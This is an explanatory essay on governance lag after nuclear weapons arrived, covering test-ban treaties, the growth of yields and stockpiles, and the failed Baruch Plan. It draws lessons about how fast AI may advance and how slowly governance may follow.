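# Governance lag after the arrival of nuclear weapons, and what it suggests about fast AI

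## What is governance lag, and what happened between 1945 and 1963?

The United States built the first nuclear weapons during the Second World War and dropped two on Japan, on Hiroshima on 6 August 1945 and on Nagasaki three days later. The Quaker peace organisation AFSC gives an estimate of 110,000 to 210,000 dead for the two cities together. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, and in November 1952 the United States set off the first thermonuclear device, a far more powerful kind of weapon. The United States, the Soviet Union and the United Kingdom did not sign the Partial Test Ban Treaty until 5 August 1963, almost eighteen years after Hiroshima. The treaty banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, but it did not ban underground tests or limit how many nuclear weapons a country could own.

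Those eighteen years are an example of governance lag, the time between the appearance of a dangerous capability and the arrival of rules or institutions that restrain it. Whether eighteen is the right number depends on some choices, which are easier to judge with a little knowledge of the weapons.

### The weapons, briefly

A fission weapon, or atomic bomb, gets its energy from splitting the heavy nuclei of uranium or plutonium. When a neutron strikes a nucleus and splits it, the nucleus releases energy and two or three more neutrons, which can split other nuclei. If enough of the material is close enough together, this chain reaction runs through it in about a millionth of a second. Engineers express the energy of the explosion, called its yield, as the weight of TNT that would release the same amount. The Hiroshima bomb yielded about 15 kilotons, equivalent to 15,000 tons of TNT.

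A thermonuclear weapon, or hydrogen bomb, uses a fission explosion to compress and heat a separate charge of heavy hydrogen until its nuclei fuse and release more energy. Designers cannot enlarge a pure fission bomb indefinitely, because too much fissile material in one place starts a chain reaction prematurely. Fusion fuel has no such limit, so the size of a hydrogen bomb is limited mainly by what can be carried. The 1952 device yielded roughly 10 megatons (a megaton is a million tons of TNT), nearly 700 times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. Explosions near the surface also throw up radioactive material, called fallout, which drifts and returns to the ground, sometimes far away. Fallout later gave the public its main reason to want a test ban.

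Two hostile states with nuclear weapons may try to stay safe through deterrence, which means preventing an attack by threatening a response that would harm the attacker more than the attack would benefit it. For the threat to work, enough weapons must survive a first strike to carry it out, and the other side must believe that somebody would give the order. Because deterrence needs no agreed rule or institution, a period in which it keeps the peace still counts as governance lag.

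### Where the clock starts and stops

The idea of governance lag predates nuclear weapons. In 1922 the American sociologist William F. Ogburn coined the term "cultural lag" for the delay between a change in technology and the adjustment of customs and institutions. Writers on law and regulation now speak of a "pacing problem". *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law* describes technologies developing ever faster while legislatures, regulators and courts, if anything, slow down, leaving some problems under obsolete rules and others without meaningful rules.

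Margan, in *The Pacing Problem Unplugged*, treats it as normal for an invention to come before its regulation, and reserves "pacing problem" for a lag that is "inordinate and unreasonable". This seems right, and it means that a lag by itself proves very little. An eighteen-year delay in regulating electric scooters would be a nuisance, but the nuclear delay is interesting because the weapons became so much more dangerous while it lasted.

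The figure of eighteen years counts from Hiroshima, after which nobody could doubt that the weapon worked. But physicists had seen the possibility years earlier. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works that draw on nuclear history for lessons about AI, describes several studies that begin with the discovery of fission in 1938. On their account, the problem of control began before the bomb existed, since the Hungarian-born physicist Leó Szilárd was already trying to persuade his colleagues to keep fission research secret. The test ban came more than 24 years after that discovery. If the hydrogen bomb was the really new danger, the count starts in November 1952 and the lag is a little under eleven years.

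The other choice is what counts as governance. The Partial Test Ban Treaty is the better end point because its signatories gave up something they had been doing. The Antarctic Treaty of December 1959 was, strictly speaking, the earliest binding ban on nuclear tests anywhere, and using it would cut the lag from Hiroshima to just over fourteen years, but it forbade nuclear explosions only in Antarctica, where nobody was testing. A stricter reader could object that limiting tests does not limit weapons, and measure instead to SALT I, the first American–Soviet agreement to cap long-range missile launchers, which would make the lag almost 27 years. Global Zero's *From SALT to START* dates that agreement to 1972, after talks that opened in 1969.

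The same difficulty arises with other technologies. EastWest Institute's *Controlling Cyber Conflict* puts the wait for the first cooperative nuclear agreements at about two decades, then considers whether the equivalent period for cyber-security began in the 1970s, with the beginnings of the internet, or in the late 1990s, when large numbers of people came online. The choice changes the count by some twenty years, as much as the whole nuclear lag. A comparison of two technologies needs the same kind of start and the same kind of finish for both, because otherwise the result mostly reflects the choice of dates.

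### Proposal, agreement and effect

A single figure also hides the fact that governments can be quick at one part of the job and very slow at another. It helps to run three measurements from the same starting date:

- **Proposal lag** is the time from a capability's appearance to the first serious plan for restraining it.
- **Agreement lag** is the time to the first binding agreement.
- **Effect lag** is the time to a measurable restraint on the capability.

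*The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (2026), which covers AI in robots and other machines that act in the physical world, divides the lag differently. Its observational, institutional and distributive lags are roughly the time needed to report a change, to respond to it, and to adjust who gains and who loses. That division helps identify where a delay comes from. Dividing the lag into proposal, agreement and effect is cruder, but each part ends with something historians can date, which matters more for a case eighty years old.

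The nuclear proposal lag was short. In June 1946, ten months after Hiroshima, the United States presented the Baruch Plan to the United Nations, under which an international authority would have taken over all dangerous nuclear activities. The Financial Times' *The time to negotiate rules for AI in nuclear weapons is now* calls the offer "unprecedented and noble", but the plan failed because of Soviet opposition. The lag could even be counted as negative, since the Danish physicist Niels Bohr pressed Churchill and Roosevelt to think about international control in 1944, a year before any bomb had exploded. But Bohr spoke for no government, so 1946 is the safer date. Ideas were plentiful in these years. Hatz cites a 2021 study by Zaidi and Dafoe, who found that proposals that would ordinarily have looked naive or extreme received serious consideration between 1944 and 1951.

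The agreement lag was eighteen years, from 1945 to the signing of the treaty in August 1963. Counting to the treaty's entry into force that October would add only about two months.

Effect lag is the hardest of the three to measure because it depends on which part of the capability one considers. The effect on open-air testing was almost immediate for the three signatories, which moved their tests underground, but France and China had not signed and went on testing in the atmosphere for years. The number of weapons took much longer to start falling. *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the world's total peaked at about 70,300 warheads in 1986, which gives an effect lag of 41 years.

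Even that figure depends on whose warheads are counted. According to the data-graphics site Voronoi, the American stockpile peaked in the late 1960s and the Soviet one in the mid-1980s, so counting only American warheads gives an effect lag of a little over twenty years. The American decline also began before any treaty capped warheads, so a fall in numbers does not show that an agreement was responsible. Something else may have restrained the arsenal, or its owner may have wanted fewer weapons. Kristensen and colleagues similarly criticize officials who credit current or recent arms control agreements with the reductions, when the overwhelming majority took place in the 1990s.

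Measured from Hiroshima, the proposal lag was under one year, the agreement lag was eighteen years, and the effect lag for the world's stockpile was about forty-one years.

### Weapons and governance, 1938 to 2026

Treaties appear in the table under their year of signature. Some of them took effect later and a few never did.

| Year | Weapons | Governance |
|---|---|---|
| 1938 | Chemists in Berlin discover fission | |
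| 1939 | | Szilárd urges physicists to keep fission research secret |
| 1942 | First self-sustaining chain reaction, in Chicago | |
| 1944 | | Bohr appeals to Churchill and Roosevelt |
| 1945 | First test (July); Hiroshima and Nagasaki (August) | |
| 1946 | | Baruch Plan for international control |
| 1949 | First Soviet test | |
| 1952 | First British test; first thermonuclear test (US) | UN sets up a Disarmament Commission |
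| 1953 | Soviet Union tests a bomb containing fusion fuel | Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" speech |
| 1954 | 15-megaton US test spreads fallout over inhabited islands | India's prime minister, Nehru, calls for a halt to tests |
| 1955 | First Soviet test of a multi-megaton design | |
| 1957 | Soviet Union flies the first intercontinental missile | International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) begins work |
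| 1958 | | Test-ban talks open; voluntary pause in testing begins |
| 1959 | | Antarctic Treaty |
| 1960 | First French test | |
| 1961 | Largest explosion ever, about 50 megatons (Soviet) | Testing pause collapses |
| 1962 | Cuban missile crisis | |
| 1963 | | US–Soviet hotline; Partial Test Ban Treaty |
| 1964 | First Chinese test | |
| 1967 | US stockpile peaks at over 31,000 warheads | Outer Space Treaty bars nuclear weapons from orbit |
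| 1968 | | Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) |
| 1972 | | SALT I; Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty |
| 1974 | First Indian test | Treaty limits underground tests to 150 kilotons |
| 1979 | | SALT II (never in force) |
| 1985 | | Reagan and Gorbachev declare that nuclear war "cannot be won" |
| 1986 | World stockpile peaks at about 70,300 warheads | Reykjavik summit ends without agreement |
| 1987 | | Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty |
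| 1991 | | START I |
| 1993 | | START II (never in force) |
| 1996 | | Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (not in force) |
| 1998 | Indian and Pakistani tests | |
| 2002 | | US leaves the ABM Treaty |
| 2006 | First North Korean test | |
| 2010 | | New START |
| 2017 | Largest North Korean test | Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons |
| 2019 | | US leaves the INF Treaty |
| 2023 | | Russia suspends its part in New START |
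| 2026 | About 12,187 warheads worldwide (January) | New START expires (February); US–China–Russia declaration (November) |

The entries for 2026 show that a gap can reopen after governments have closed part of it. The agreement lag misses this because it records only when the first binding rule arrived, not how long the rules last. New START, the last treaty capping American and Russian long-range weapons, expired on 5 February. Liang (2026), in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*, reports that Washington never answered a Russian offer to keep observing the limits informally. SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), the source of the January warhead count, forecasts that the long decline in the world total will reverse in the coming years. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*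 (2026) reports that in November the leaders of the United States, China and Russia promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no timetable and announced no arms control talks.

### Why the case comes up in debates about AI

People who worry about AI turn to this history for several reasons. Hatz finds that researchers justify the comparison on the grounds that both technologies grew out of scientific breakthroughs, have civilian and military uses, and matter greatly to rival states. Often they argue from the scale of the possible harm, for which nuclear weapons are the nearest precedent. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) adds a practical reason, that people in the AI field already share intuitions about nuclear deterrence. Another reason is the speed of change. A participant quoted in *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*, from the ITU,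 the United Nations agency for telecommunications, called the pacing problem probably the greatest challenge in governing AI. The nuclear record seems to show how much a technology can change before governance catches up. By 1961, two years before the Partial Test Ban Treaty, the Soviet Union had set off a bomb more than 3,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. If frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, improves faster than bombs did, a delay of the same length would cover a much larger change. Some researchers place AI today in the equivalent of the years between 1938 and 1945, when nuclear weapons were foreseeable but did not yet exist. On that reading, the governance lag for the most dangerous systems has not begun, and a proposal made now would be early, as Bohr's was.

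## How suddenly did nuclear weapons arrive, and how fast did they grow?

How abruptly nuclear weapons arrived depends on the measure. The first bombs were thousands of times as powerful as any earlier explosive of the same weight, but they were hardly an improvement in explosive power per dollar. Physicists had also known for years that such a weapon might be possible.

### Power for weight

In *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* (2014), AI Impacts researchers interested in whether AI might advance in sudden leaps compared the bomb with earlier explosives. They used the relative effectiveness factor, which is the number of kilograms of TNT that would produce the same explosion as one kilogram of the material, so TNT scores 1. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, describes explosives rising from about 0.5 to about 2 on this scale over roughly a thousand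 years. Fat Man, the bomb dropped on Nagasaki, scored about 4,500.

Assuming that explosives had been improving exponentially, AI Impacts estimated that they would have taken about 7,000 years to reach Fat Man's score at the old rate. A rough calculation from Grace's figures gives about 5,600 years. The rise from 0.5 to 2 was two doublings in a thousand years, or 500 years each, and going from 2 to 4,500 takes about eleven more. Assuming a straight-line trend instead, or leaving out early gunpowder, still gives more than 3,000 years. The comparison slightly understates the jump, because AI Impacts counted the weight of the whole nuclear bomb but only the explosive filling of the conventional ones.

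Extending the old trend to the year 8900 shows how useless it was as a guide to what came next; it does not predict what chemists would have achieved by then. AI Impacts attributes the jump to the fact that atomic nuclei hold vastly more energy per kilogram than the chemical bonds in earlier explosives. No intermediate source of energy was available, so engineers could not have first built explosives ten or a hundred times as strong as TNT.

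Few technologies have a gap like that, so the bomb is a poor guide to technology in general. Grace's team looked at 37 technological trends and found ten events that clearly added more than a century of progress at once. About a third of the trends contained at least one such event. But the team had chosen many of the trends because someone suspected they contained a jump, so a third is at best an upper limit for all technologies.

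### Cost for power

AI Impacts found no such leap in the cost of explosive energy. Its estimate for the bomb rests partly on an anecdote in which the pilot, just before take-off for Nagasaki, tells an admiral that his bomb cost about $25 million. In 2014 dollars, that is around $16,800 per ton of TNT equivalent. Spreading the cost of the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme that developed the bomb, over the nine bombs built by 1946 raises the figure to about $111,000. TNT had cost about $10,500 a ton in 1920, and ammonium nitrate, another common explosive, about $5,600 for the same energy.

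This evidence is weak, as AI Impacts acknowledges. The conventional prices cover only the explosive material, not the bomb's casing, fuse and assembly, so they may be much too low. Still, even estimates this crude would have shown if nuclear explosives were a thousand times cheaper than TNT. AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* offers one possible explanation. People search hard for small improvements on the measures they care most about, which may make progress on those measures smoother, and they care more about cost than about explosive power per kilogram.

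Dollars per ton may be the wrong measure, however. A reply to *The abruptness of nuclear weapons*, an online forum post about the same question, argued that the time needed to destroy a target would be a better one. Conventional bombing could match the destruction of a nuclear attack, but it took whole campaigns, whereas one aircraft destroyed Hiroshima in a morning. The objection seems right for governance, since a state that can destroy a city with one aircraft poses a different problem from one that needs hundreds, whatever the explosive costs.

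### How much warning was there?

The first nuclear test took place in July 1945, about six and a half years after the discovery of fission in December 1938. In that time, explosives advanced about as much as they would have in seven thousand years at the earlier pace.

Physicists could see much of this coming. AI Impacts' *What's up with nuclear weapons?* dates their general belief that a bomb was plausible to about 1939, after which the United States spent roughly 1% of its 1943 GDP on the project over a few years. That money may have caused the leap, but AI Impacts suggests that the prospect of a leap may also have attracted the money. There was little point in spending small sums every year on a weapon that needed an enormous effort before it would work at all, so governments had reason to wait and then to hurry. Wartime secrecy meant that few people outside the projects could use the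 warning, and most of the world learned of the bomb when the United States dropped it.

The US arsenal took years to build after the first successful test. The US Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile* lists two warheads at the end of 1945, nine in 1946, 13 in 1947 and 50 in 1948. *The abruptness of nuclear weapons* estimates that the weapons took about four years to make and about four more to substantially overtake conventional explosives. Several people who replied to the post doubted that the United States could have defeated the Soviet Union with its early stockpile, because it had few bombs and its bombers were slow and vulnerable.

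The first plan for international control came in June 1946, when the world's entire nuclear arsenal would have fitted in a large garage. The bomb was a sudden jump in destructive power, but few had been built. Any agreement reached before the arsenals grew would have had to come in these early years.

### The largest explosion

People most often describe the growth that followed in terms of explosive yield. The Department of Energy's *Proposed Declassification of the Yields of Retired Nuclear Weapons* (2000) lists the Hiroshima bomb at 15 kilotons and both the first test and the Nagasaki bomb at 21 kilotons. The thermonuclear device of November 1952 yielded 10.4 megatons, and an American test in March 1954 yielded 15 megatons. The Soviet Tsar Bomba of October 1961 yielded about 50 megatons, which is still the record according to *The rise and fall of nuclear weapons testing* (Olson, 2026).

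From Hiroshima to the test of March 1954, the record yield rose from 15 kilotons to 15 megatons, a factor of 1,000. That is almost exactly ten doublings in 103 months, or a little over ten months each.

The arithmetic is correct, but the doubling time tells one very little. The largest American explosion before the thermonuclear device was a test of 225 kilotons in May 1951, and adding it breaks the record into quite different stretches:

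| Period | Largest yield so far | Doubling time within the period |
|---|---|---|
| August 1945 to May 1951 | 15 to 225 kilotons | About 18 months |
| May 1951 to November 1952 | 225 kilotons to 10.4 megatons | About 3 months |
| November 1952 to March 1954 | 10.4 to 15 megatons | About 30 months |
| March 1954 to October 1961 | 15 to 50 megatons | About 53 months |
| Since October 1961 | No increase | None |

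None of these periods has a doubling time of ten months. The figure averages slow growth with one very large jump, when designers moved from fission to fusion. An analyst who extrapolated the ten-month trend from 1954 would have expected explosions of more than 7,000 megatons by the time of Tsar Bomba.

Explosive power per unit of weight also jumped again. Grace (2015), in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity*, puts the best explosive at 4,500 times the potency of TNT in 1945 and 5 million times by 1960, a further increase of about 1,100-fold. A government that had worked out rules for Hiroshima-type bombs would have faced far more powerful weapons seven years later. This is the best argument for treating the hydrogen bomb as a new capability with its own governance lag.

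### The stockpiles

Production is a better candidate for an exponential trend. The American warhead totals below come from the Department of Energy's declassified counts, with the 1963 total taken from its *Transparency in the U.S. Nuclear Weapons Stockpile* (2024). The average yields are total megatonnage divided by the number of warheads. Only estimates exist for the Soviet Union, and those used here come from a table reprinted in *Global Nuclear Stockpiles, 1945-2009* by CNDP, an Indian disarmament coalition.

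| Year | US warheads | Total US yield (megatons) | Average US warhead | Soviet warheads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1946 | 9 | 0.18 | 20 kilotons | 0 |
| 1950 | 299 | 9.5 | 32 kilotons | 5 |
| 1952 | 841 | 50 | 59 kilotons | 50 |
| 1954 | 1,703 | 339 | 199 kilotons | 150 |
| 1955 | 2,422 | 2,880 | 1.2 megatons | 200 |
| 1957 | 5,543 | 17,546 | 3.2 megatons | 660 |
| 1960 | 18,638 | 20,491 | 1.1 megatons | 1,605 |
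| 1961 | 22,229 | 10,948 | 490 kilotons | 2,471 |
| 1963 | 28,133 | 15,977 | 570 kilotons | 4,238 |

Between 1950 and 1960 the American stockpile grew from 299 warheads to 18,638, a factor of about 62, doubling about every 20 months. CNDP's unofficial figures for the same years, 369 and 20,434, give a doubling time of nearly 21 months, so the result does not depend much on which count is used. It is also more consistent within the decade than the yield figure, since the doubling time from 1955 to 1960 was again about 20 months. In 1960 alone the United States built at least 7,178 warheads, almost twenty a day.

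The Soviet figures deserve more caution. Wikipedia's *Historical nuclear weapons stockpiles and nuclear tests by country* gives the same values for 1950, 1955 and 1960, but the tables may agree only because they share a source. It draws on the Nuclear Notebook, a long-running series of estimates in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of nuclear warhead stockpiles* (2026) warns that the exact numbers are secret and that the estimates rely on public information, historical records and occasional leaks. If the figures are right, the Soviet total doubled about every 14 months over the 1950s, though it started from five weapons. Between 1955 and 1960 it doubled every 20 months, the same pace as the American total.

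The Soviet arsenal grew at a similar rate, some years later. The Soviet Union had about as many warheads in 1960 as the United States had in 1954. An appendix to the National Academy of Sciences' *The Future of U.S. Nuclear Weapons Policy* (1997) puts the American lead in numbers during the build-up at six to ten years.

This exponential growth ended too. The American stockpile less than doubled between 1960 and its peak of 31,255 warheads in 1967. The Soviet stockpile kept growing and passed 40,700 warheads in 1986, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2005). *Global nuclear weapons inventories, 1945–2013* (Kristensen and Norris, 2013) estimates that all countries have built more than 125,000 warheads since 1945, about 97% of them American, Soviet or Russian.

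The United States had two nuclear warheads at the end of 1945 and about 28,000 when it signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty in 1963. Almost all of that growth came after 1950. An agreement in the first five years would have had to deal with a few hundred weapons, but during the next thirteen years of delay the stockpile grew roughly a hundredfold.

### Why bigger bombs stopped mattering

The average yield of American warheads peaked in 1957 at 3.2 megatons. By 1961 it had fallen to about half a megaton, even though the Soviet Tsar Bomba had just set the record for the most powerful weapon ever tested. The total yield of the American stockpile peaked in 1960 and fell by almost half the next year, while the number of warheads rose by about 3,600. By the time of the National Academy's appendix, the average warhead yield was just above 200 kilotons.

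Geometry explains a good part of this. The distance at which a blast destroys buildings grows with about the cube root of the yield. A bomb a thousand times as powerful reaches about ten times as far and destroys about a hundred times the area, so most of the extra energy is wasted. Ten one-megaton warheads aimed at separate places can destroy roughly twice as much area as one ten-megaton warhead, and an enemy has to stop ten weapons instead of one.

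Accuracy matters even more against a small, well-protected target such as a buried missile launcher. If a warhead lands half as far from the target, it can do the same damage with about one-eighth of the yield. Once engineers could improve guidance, increasing the yield was a clumsy way to make a weapon more effective. Light warheads also suited missiles better, since every extra kilogram shortened their range. Tsar Bomba weighed about 27 tonnes, and the Soviet Union never adopted it as a regular weapon.

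The average American warhead was about 160 times as powerful in 1957, when average yield peaked, as in 1946. The common statement that hydrogen bombs were a thousand times as powerful as fission bombs, which the Carnegie Endowment repeats, is true of the largest tests but describes the arsenals poorly. It would therefore be misleading to compare the thousandfold figure with the improvement in another technology's typical products.

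The fall in total yield also makes effect lag harder to measure. The United States was replacing large bombs with more numerous and more usable ones, so judging by megatons alone would misleadingly date restraint of its arsenal to 1960, fifteen years after Hiroshima and before any treaty restricted the weapons. A capability can shrink on the measure that an agreement might have chosen while becoming more dangerous on another. Counting warheads has a similar weakness, because it treats a small battlefield weapon and a city-destroying bomb as equal. NRDC's *Table of US Nuclear Warheads*, compiled by an American environmental group that tracked the arsenals, classes about two-thirds of the 1960 stockpile as non-strategic, which mostly meant weapons for battlefields, air defence and other shorter-range uses.

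### From bombers to missiles

In 1945 a crew had to fly the bomb to its target in a propeller-driven aircraft. In August 1957 the Soviet Union successfully tested the R-7, the first intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM). Grace calculates that it cut the shortest delivery time between Moscow and New York from about 14 hours to about 24 minutes, though she counts only flight time and calls the calculation rough. A mid-1950s jet bomber could have made the trip in closer to nine hours, so the improvement over the best aircraft was probably closer to twentyfold than to the thirty-fivefold her figures imply. It was still a jump, and it is another of the ten large discontinuities on her list.

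Unlike the jump in explosive power, the jump in speed followed from trends that people could watch. A ballistic missile burns its fuel early and then coasts, so its range depends on how fast it is going when the engine stops. To cross an ocean, it has to go far faster than any bomber. Rockets could therefore improve gradually for years without affecting intercontinental warfare, and the first one with enough range necessarily had the speed as well. Grace argues that someone comparing the progress of rockets and aircraft could have predicted the change.

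Most people noticed the Soviet intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) because of Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, which a version of the same rocket put into orbit on 4 October 1957. Sputnik carried a radio transmitter and no weapon, but a rocket that could launch a satellite could plainly threaten cities on another continent. This public demonstration came well before any large missile force existed. NRDC's table lists only six American warheads on ICBMs in 1959 and 13 in 1960. By 1964 there were 952, plus 605 on submarine missiles, but bombers still accounted for 6,471, about four-fifths of the strategic total.

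Like the bomb, the missile leapt in performance in one test, and the arsenal took years to follow. Sputnik showed governments that they might soon have minutes instead of hours to decide whether an attack was real, at a time when most of the weapons could still be recalled after take-off.

### The number of nuclear-armed states

The fourth measure, the number of nuclear-armed states, grew much more slowly. It took four years to double from one to two, with the Soviet test of 1949, and another eleven to double to four, with the French test of 1960. China became the fifth in 1964.

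After 1964, the count of nuclear-armed states depends partly on judgement. Israel has never confirmed or denied having nuclear weapons, though Kristensen and Norris cite an American intelligence estimate of about 80 warheads in 1999. India's 1974 test did not immediately lead to a deployed arsenal. South Africa eliminated its weapons in 1990, according to USAFacts' *How many nuclear weapons does the US have*, and Kazakhstan, Belarus and Ukraine had given up the arsenals they inherited from the Soviet Union by 1996. Kristensen and Norris counted nine nuclear-armed states in 2013, and there are still nine in 2026, less than double the number in 1964.

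## Why did the first plan for international control fail?

For four years after Hiroshima, only the United States had nuclear weapons. In that time governments made their one serious attempt to put the whole technology under international control, and by the end of 1946 it had failed. Soviet opposition is the usual explanation and probably the most important one. But the American plan was also hard for any rival to accept, and it came after several people had urged an earlier and simpler approach.

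### Warnings before Hiroshima

The earliest attempt at restraint came early in 1939, when Szilárd, who feared a German bomb, asked physicists in the United States and France to stop publishing their measurements of the neutrons that fission releases. Enrico Fermi, in New York, reluctantly agreed. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris published anyway that spring, which left others little reason to hold back. In 1940 American physicists organised a voluntary system for withholding papers, and Wu (1972), in *The Baruch Plan*, a study for the US Congress, notes that scientists had adopted secrecy well before the Manhattan Project began. But in 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that work on fission had vanished from Western journals, guessed why, and wrote to Stalin urging him to start a bomb programme.

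Szilárd wanted to keep the weapon from one enemy. He also helped start the American project by drafting the warning to Roosevelt that Albert Einstein signed in August 1939. Secrecy could slow a rival down, but it was not a plan for a world where several countries had the bomb.

Bohr wanted such an arrangement and thought it required telling the Soviet Union about the bomb project. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) describes his meetings with Churchill in May 1944 and Roosevelt that August, at which he asked them to do this and to open talks on control. His July 1944 memorandum called for a full exchange of information and some guarantee of common security, but left out how anyone would check compliance or what would happen to existing plants. Bohr believed that Stalin would be more likely to trust an offer made before the United States had a bomb to threaten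 him with. Churchill expected the bomb to keep the Soviet Union in check and saw no reason to share it. In September he and Roosevelt rejected the idea of telling the world about the project and agreed that someone should make sure Bohr was not leaking secrets to the Russians.

Later that month Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who ran American wartime science, sent similar advice to Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War. They warned that other countries could catch up within four years and that the United States could not monopolise the raw materials. They proposed publishing everything except manufacturing and military details, with inspections by an international organisation. Stimson took the problem seriously, but in December he advised Roosevelt to give the Soviet Union no atomic information without a "real quid pro quo", such as more liberal government at home. By September 1945 he had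 dropped that condition and proposed a direct agreement in which the Soviet Union would not develop a bomb and the West would promise not to use its own. He presented the idea to the Cabinet just before he retired.

A committee of Manhattan Project scientists in Chicago, chaired by the physicist James Franck and including Szilárd, wrote the Franck Report in June 1945. They asked the government to demonstrate the bomb to representatives of the United Nations, in a desert or on a barren island, before using it on Japan. They argued that a country that had built such a weapon in secret and dropped it without warning would struggle to persuade others that it could be trusted to give the weapon up. Four senior scientists advising the government, including Oppenheimer and Fermi, replied that they could think of no demonstration likely to end the war. The United States bombed Hiroshima eight weeks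 after the report.

All this advice went in secret to a few officials who were busy trying to finish the war. Congress and the public could not debate the question because they did not know about the bomb. Bohr's proposal also required Churchill and Roosevelt to give up an advantage before they knew what it was worth.

### From a declaration to a plan

Once the bomb was public, governments moved quickly. On 15 November 1945, Truman and the prime ministers of Britain and Canada, Clement Attlee and Mackenzie King, declared that no adequate defence against atomic weapons existed and that no country could keep a monopoly on them. They proposed a United Nations commission to work out international control. They also conceded that no system of safeguards could by itself stop a nation bent on aggression.

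At a meeting of foreign ministers in Moscow in December 1945, the Soviet Union agreed to a UN Atomic Energy Commission. The General Assembly created the commission on 24 January 1946, less than six months after Hiroshima, and told it to propose ways of eliminating atomic weapons from national arsenals, with inspection and other safeguards against cheating.

The United States still needed a proposal. A committee chaired by Dean Acheson, the Under Secretary of State, gave the technical work to a panel of five consultants led by David Lilienthal, head of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power company. Lilienthal and Oppenheimer were joined by three industrial executives, and Oppenheimer did much of the thinking. After about seven weeks the panel produced the Acheson–Lilienthal Report, published as Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946), *A Report on the International Control of Atomic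 Energy*.

### How the authority would have worked

The consultants began with the obvious scheme, a ban on the bomb checked by inspectors, and unanimously gave it up. Making atomic power and making bombs involve mostly the same steps, so an inspector at a national plant would have to work out its owners' intentions as well as their activities. A single uranium-enrichment plant using diffusion would need about 300 inspectors, who would have to question staff of every rank. The consultants doubted that good scientists would want such a job. They also thought that inspectors who did no research of their own would fail to recognise a factory that worked on a new principle.

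The plan would have made the dangerous activities themselves illegal for nations. Only an international Atomic Development Authority would have been allowed to supply the raw materials, produce plutonium and enriched uranium, and research atomic explosives. If a government opened a uranium mine, the mine would be a violation whatever its stated purpose, so inspectors would only need to find it.

The plan depended on the fact that uranium is the only natural material that can sustain a chain reaction, so no one could make a bomb without it. Thorium cannot sustain one alone, but a reactor that already has enough uranium can turn thorium into bomb material. The Authority would therefore own or lease every useful deposit of both metals, run the mines and refineries, and keep surveying the world for new deposits.

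Nations and companies could do the safer work under licence, such as using radioactive tracers in medicine and running small research reactors. Eventually they could also run power stations on fuel leased from the Authority, which would first "denature" it by mixing in material that made it unsuitable for bombs. The consultants estimated that a government seizing the fuel from one such power station would need two or three years to make a few weapons. Much of the inspection would consist of visits by the Authority's own engineers, who would also provide help. The Authority might have to convince the International Court that it had a case before entering a suspicious site elsewhere.

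The consultants acknowledged that the Authority could not have defended its plants against the country they stood in. They proposed spreading plants and stockpiles among countries, so that a government that seized those on its own territory would know that its rivals could do the same. A seizure would also give other countries an unmistakable warning of atomic war and time to respond, though the plan could not guarantee that war would be prevented.

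Denaturing was the plan's weakest technical point. Less than two weeks after the plan was published, a Department of State press release, *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946), said that public questions about the method had led General Leslie Groves, head of the Manhattan Project, to call a meeting of the project's scientists. Zaidi and Dafoe call denaturing technically impossible. That is fair for plutonium but slightly too strong for uranium, which can be diluted so that it is useless in a bomb until someone enriches it again. Without reliable denaturing, fewer power stations would have counted as safe, and the Authority would have had to run more of them itself.

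Uranium also turned out to be less rare than people believed in 1946. According to *The Race to Nonproliferation* (Summerscales, 2026), prospectors had found so much by the 1950s that controlling every mine was no longer practical. The Authority might have worked for a few years and then needed a different basis.

### What Baruch changed

Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier who had advised earlier presidents, to present the American proposal. Baruch kept the Authority but gave private industry a larger part in mining and refining. He also added a demand for "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" of violators, which he made in his speech of 14 June 1946, published as *The Baruch Plan* (1946). Zaidi and Dafoe note that the punishment could have included atomic attack.

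Baruch also wanted to suspend the veto, which lets any of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council block its decisions. He argued that a government that seized one of the Authority's plants might have a bomb within twelve months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret, so there was no time for a debate that the offender could block. But the Soviet Union expected to be outvoted in the Council and saw the veto as its protection.

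Baruch gained very little by insisting that no country be able to veto penalties for breaking the agreement. The only real penalty for a great power was war, and other countries could go to war without the Security Council's permission. His insistence also gave the Soviet Union a respectable reason to refuse the plan.

Five days later Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, presented a plan of his own.

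| | Acheson–Lilienthal Report | Baruch Plan | Gromyko Plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous plants | Authority owns and runs them | Authority owns or manages them | Remain national |
| Uranium mining | Authority runs it | Mostly private, under supervision | Remains national |
| Punishment | Left open | Certain, with no veto | Under each country's own laws; veto stays |
| Existing bombs | Given up at a stage to be negotiated | Given up once controls work | Destroyed within three months |

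The deepest disagreement was about the order of events. The United States wanted working controls before it gave up its bombs, while the Soviet Union wanted the bombs banned and destroyed first. Each order left one side exposed. The Soviet Union would have had to open its territory to foreign surveyors under the American plan while the United States kept its weapons and could still walk away, which Zaidi and Dafoe describe as a hidden American veto. The Soviet plan would have required the United States to destroy its bombs without knowing whether anybody else was building them. Three months was plenty of time to dismantle the nine bombs the United States had that year, but far too little to set up an inspectorate.

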